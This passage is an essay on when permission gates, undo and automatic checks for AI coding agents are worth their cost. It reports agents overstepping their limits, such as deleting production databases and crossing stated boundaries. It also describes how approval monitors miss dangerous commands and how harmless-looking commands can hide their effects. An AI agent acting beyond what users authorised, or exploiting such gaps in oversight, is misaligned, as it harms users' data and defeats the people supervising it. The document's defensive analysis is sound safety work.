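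A single report can still reveal a possible failure, such as a token for managing web domains that can also delete a database, and anyone who hosts data can then check whether their own tokens work that way. Hosting companies have much better data than the press on how often failures happen. Railway, for instance, should be able to count how many API deletions customers reverse within its 48-hour soft-delete window, and how many requests for help arrive after the window has closed.

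## When checking beforehand is worth its cost

A check takes time or money whenever it runs, including the many times when the action was fine. The benefit depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the action is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action stands
- q, the share of that loss that recovery gives back
- g, the share of wrong actions that the gate catches
- c, the cost of the gate per action

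Without a gate, an action does p × L × (1 − q) of lasting damage on average. The gate prevents the share g of this, so it pays when

p × L × (1 − q) × g > c

Here are three cases with invented numbers. The gate catches 80% of mistakes (g = 0.8) and costs $0.50 per action.

- The agent edits a file. It gets 2% of edits wrong, a bad edit costs $100, and a saved copy gives back 95% of that. The gate saves 0.02 × $100 × 0.05 × 0.8 = $0.08, so it doesn't pay.
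- The agent emails a customer. One email in 100 is wrong, the damage is $500, and an apology recovers 10% of it. The gate saves 0.01 × $500 × 0.9 × 0.8 = $3.60, about seven times its cost.
- The agent deletes something in production. One deletion in 500 is wrong, the loss is $100,000, and backups recover half. The gate saves 0.002 × $100,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 = $80.

Even a perfect gate would lose money on the file edit, because the lasting damage is only $0.10 on average. Without the saved copy, q is 0 and the same gate saves $1.60 per edit, so it is worth using. A good undo therefore removes most of the reason to check beforehand.

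If people approve by habit, g might fall to 0.2:

| Action | Average lasting damage | Gate saves at g = 0.8 | Gate saves at g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | $0.10 | $0.08 | $0.02 |
| Customer email | $4.50 | $3.60 | $0.90 |
| Production deletion | $100 | $80 | $20 |

Checking emails before the agent sends them is still worthwhile, but only barely, and not if g, the share of mistakes the check catches, falls below about 0.11. Checking production deletions beforehand is worthwhile even if the check catches only one mistake in 100.

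The $0.50 is probably high for the time alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds doing so, about 8 seconds each. At $50 an hour, that is $0.11 per action, which is still more than the gate on a file edit saves. The rest of the $0.50 allows for broken concentration and the time the agent waits for an answer.

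### What people catch when an agent asks

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of proposed actions if 2% were wrong.

An experiment in the August announcement provides a better measure. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and in each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

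The testers weren't protecting their own files, so people guarding real work may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with its own automatic check. Still, a drop from 17% to 5% is large. At g = 0.05, the gate on customer emails saves only about $0.23, which is less than the gate costs.

So an unnecessary prompt can make a necessary one less useful. Suppose an agent makes 100 file edits and then one production deletion. If only the deletion triggers a prompt, a user who catches 17% of mistakes gets $17 of protection from that prompt. If the user has already approved all 100 edits, the protection falls to $5. The edit prompts also cost $50 of attention and prevent at most $1.70 of damage.

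Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to say this as the rest (61% against 67%), a difference small enough to be chance. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and about a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. People probably underreport this. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

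Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking for approval to run shell commands. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file damage they studied.

Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, did much better than Anthropic's testers. Those who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for. They answered only 18 prompts, each in plain language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on a single line, which people without technical training usually can't judge.

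People seem to review more carefully when there is more to review. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its single actions, though they may reject a plan merely because they would have done the job differently. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands.

Asking less often may not be enough to restore people's attention. Another group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They mostly chose "ask" and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. But they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, against 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. Yan compared whole designs and can't say which feature caused the difference. The groups also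 weren't fully randomized, because later recruits all went into the group with rules.

Reviewing many changes at once is another way to lower the cost. The gate saves only $0.08 per file edit, but over 100 edits that adds up to $8, which pays for almost ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. So a single review of the combined changes can save money when 100 separate prompts don't, as long as the reviewer can still understand all the changes. In the same developer survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write.

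### Undo instead of confirmation

Interface designers argued about this long before coding agents existed. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, borrowed from Asimov, as Weld and Etzioni had. UXmatters' *First Do No Harm* (2009) quotes his first law of interface design, which begins "A computer shall not harm your work". Raskin also observed that people get used to routine questions. In Salon's (2000) summary of his argument, someone who has clicked "OK" many times will click it again when they should have clicked "Cancel", and will then need a workable undo.

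In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, Platt asked readers whether a confirmation box had ever made them stop and click "No", and said he had never seen it happen.

Aza Raskin, Jef's son, gave the fullest version of the argument in 2007, in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. When a program asks whether you really want to quit, he argued, closing the window and clicking "OK" soon become a single gesture, so you click before you think. Making the warning more prominent only makes people want to get rid of it faster. The game *Guild Wars* tried to force players to think by making them type a character's name before deleting it, but he argued that this makes people concentrate on the typing and not on whether they want to lose the character. He proposed dropping the warning, doing what the user asked, and offering to reverse it, as Gmail did with deleted messages.

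In terms of the formula, he was describing actions with g close to 0 and q close to 1, for which no gate is worthwhile. His argument is convincing for people deleting their own work, which was his subject, but it doesn't apply to a message that has already reached a customer, where q is low. One reader also commented that undo is hard to define in a document that several people are editing.

Confirmation prompts have a better chance of being useful with agents than with ordinary software, because a prompt may be how the user first learns of the command an agent is proposing. Somebody who clicks "delete" already knows what they meant to do and learns nothing new from a confirmation box. Anthropic's testers, however, mostly didn't take advantage of this.

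In the older debate, Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find vigilance "extremely annoying". Their example, already common in 1994, was the message asking whether you really want to delete all your files. They didn't expect their own check to annoy anyone, because the planner ran it without asking the user.

### Automatic checks

If people answer permission prompts badly, a program could answer them instead. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second language model, which allows or blocks each command based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed the testers.

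The result depends heavily on the test. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize overwriting the shared history.

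*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode from outside. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Many of these actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode lets through unchecked because users can review them in version control. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the check since. Across different tests, g has ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9.

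An automatic check also stops some harmless actions. Auto mode's quick first filter wrongly flags 8.5% of routine commands. A slower review of the flagged commands cuts this to 0.4%, but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent usually tries another way.

If an automatic check costs one cent and catches 80% of mistakes, it is worth running even on the file edit, where it saves $0.08. Because such a cheap check can run on every action, people can focus on the few where a mistake could cause large, lasting losses. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

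Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Commands that look harmless

People and programs both judge commands badly when the text doesn't show what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build files and build a program again. `clean` runs instructions from a file called the Makefile, which delete the `build` folder in one project and the source code and git history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

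Zhong and colleagues make the same point about `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever is in the script. The Prisma command that emptied a live database was called `diff`, which suggests it only compares things. Sometimes whether a command does harm depends on an identifier. Abdelwahab describes Railway's `volumeDelete` request, which identifies the volume by a long ID that doesn't show whether a business depends on that volume.

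A check works better if it examines the state the command will act on as well as the command itself. Auto mode now reads the project's git status before allowing or blocking `git reset --hard`, so it can detect whether there is uncommitted work to lose.

Wu, Chen and colleagues go further with a system called Caper, which runs the command before deciding. It works as follows:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works.
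2. It runs the command there without network access and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts.
3. Another language model compares a short report of these effects with what the user asked for.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that secretly destroyed files. The tool caused harm in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same command but a safe tool, and Caper blocked only 1% of these. Checks that read only text tended to block both versions.

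These tasks were built to show the weakness that Caper fixes, so the gap will be smaller in ordinary use. On a broader set of 682 tasks from another group, harm got through in 6.7% of them with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the others. Caper can only try out commands whose effects it can reverse, so it can't send an email as a test.

### How often agents go wrong, and how soon anyone notices

There is less evidence for p. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, found that agents with no gate crossed a stated boundary in 4 of 60 runs. That is about 7% per run, or roughly 0.0013 per action if each run had 50 actions. Sixty runs are too few for a precise estimate, and p surely varies a lot between models and tasks.

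The value of q depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake, and some users in Zhong and colleagues' reports found out late or not at all. Those who never found out were mostly victims of silent credential theft, which security researchers reported. Suppose that one bad file edit in ten comes to light only after the tool has deleted its saved copies. Then q falls from 0.95 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the saving from a gate that catches 80% of bad edits nearly triples, from $0.08 to $0.23 per edit, which is still less than the gate costs.

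People are unlikely to report mistakes they haven't noticed, so the real share of late discoveries is probably higher than in these 290 reported cases.

### When the average misleads

The formula works with averages, which suit small losses that recur often. If the backup in the production deletion example restores everything half the time and nothing the other half, the average lasting damage is $100 per deletion. That would be an ordinary business expense if every deletion lost that much, but one in 1,000 loses $100,000 and the rest lose nothing.

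A company whose agent makes 500 such deletions a year has a 39% chance of at least one total loss. A gate that catches 80% of mistakes lowers this to about 10%. If people approve by habit and the gate catches only 20%, the chance is still 33%. For a company that couldn't survive the loss, these percentages matter more than the average.

Relying on the average can also lead to the wrong decision. If the agent gets only one deletion in 200,000 wrong, the gate saves an average of $0.20 per deletion, which is less than it costs. An insurer covering thousands of companies could reasonably skip it. But a company that would have to close after a bad deletion would lose the whole business. If the business is worth $2 million, the gate saves an average of $4 per deletion, which is more than it costs.

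Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the worst mistakes often damage the backup too. PocketOS lost access to its backups in the same request that deleted its database. A company that estimates q from everyday recoveries will overestimate it for such mistakes.

### Whether undo makes people or agents bolder

If people know they can undo a mistake, they may check less carefully or let the agent try riskier things, which would lower g and raise p. Aza Raskin saw this as a benefit, writing that with a good undo people can close their work "with reckless abandon". He is probably right about file edits, because if a saved copy recovers 95% of the loss, mistakes would have to become 20 times as common before the user was worse off than with no copy. For the customer email, where recovery gives back only 10%, the user would be worse off once mistakes became about 11% more common.

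The danger is therefore that someone who has let an agent edit files freely for a month, and has undone its occasional mistakes in seconds, may also stop reading its requests to send emails or make payments.

No study seems to have measured whether this happens, for users or for agents. The closest evidence is self-reported. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who relies on backups and git to make mistakes recoverable, and three others who pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. In their survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in such an environment. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Giving a reversible agent more autonomy may be sensible, so none of this shows that people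 give agents too much.

In Yan's study, participants who set rules then approved more overreach, which suggests that people can be less careful when they have a safeguard. But that safeguard was a set of rules, not an undo. The STRATUS and YoloFS trials tested agents with and without undo, but they counted repairs and caught mistakes, not how many risky commands the agents tried.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action can be rolled back and how. That would let people save their attention for actions they can't undo. It might also encourage them to approve anything labelled reversible, even when the label is wrong. An experiment could give people or agents the same tasks with and without the label, then count the destructive commands they approve or attempt and measure the damage left at the end.
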